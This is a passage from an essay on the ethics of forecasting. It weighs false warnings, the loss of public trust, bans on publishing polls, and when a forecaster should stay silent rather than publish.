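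The best-known objection is that people will stop believing her. Suppose her office also forecasts floods, which happen regardless of the forecast, and that each flood warning saves as many lives as preventing one epidemic. A false epidemic warning that prevents an epidemic saves that many lives now. If it also has a probability r of making people ignore the next N flood warnings, the expected loss later is rN times as many lives. With ten floods ahead, the false warning does more good than harm only if r is below 10%.

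The size of r depends on what people see. If they know that the measures stopped the epidemic, the warning may even increase their trust. If the measures are hard to notice, or someone leaks the forecaster's private calculation, people may correctly conclude that she lied to them.

### Withholding forecasts in practice

Some countries require forecasters to abstain. Italy forbids publishing opinion polls in the last 15 days before a vote, and France forbids it on the day before and the day itself. These bans apply to every pollster regardless of the results, so voters can't infer anything from a missing poll, unlike the depositors who could draw conclusions from the bank analyst's silence. But parties can still commission private polls, so they may know more about the race than voters do.

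Some evidence suggests that election forecasts affect behaviour. In experiments that Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes published in 2020, people who saw a candidate's probability of winning became more certain of the result. They were also less willing to vote in a game that imitated an election. The game had small stakes, so it may be weak evidence about real elections. The findings also don't automatically justify a ban on polls, which report shares of the vote rather than probabilities of winning.

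Forecasters can also abstain about part of the future, like the Covid-19 researchers whom Boeken and colleagues mention. A short-term forecast is easier to get right, but it leaves out the later weeks, whose outcomes the authorities would have the most time to change.

### When each side recommends silence

A forecaster who cares only about her score should abstain if abstaining would score better than any forecast she could give, however many people the epidemic would kill. If she cares about consequences, she has to compare what would happen if she stayed silent with what would happen after each forecast she is willing to publish.

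The score and the consequences can conflict in either direction. If the authorities take measures by default and drop them only when the forecaster announces 50% or less, she should stay silent as long as the measures do more good than harm, but with c above 1/4 she scores better by announcing 50%. In the original threshold example, with c below 1/4, she scores better by staying silent, but then the epidemic comes.

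In that case she should first offer the authorities separate forecasts with and without measures. She has to choose between silence and a false warning only if they insist on a single number. The warning is easiest to defend if the authorities have agreed beforehand that any figure above 50% means "act", because it then deceives nobody who knows about the agreement. Without such an agreement, she has good reason to abstain if the measures could do serious harm, or if people's lives depend on their believing her other warnings.

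The case for silence is usually weaker when a correct forecast exists. In the newspaper's bank-run example, announcing 100% gets the best score, but a forecast of 10% is correct and far better for the bank. Silence would be better than forecasting 10% only if the risk of a run without a forecast were below 10%.
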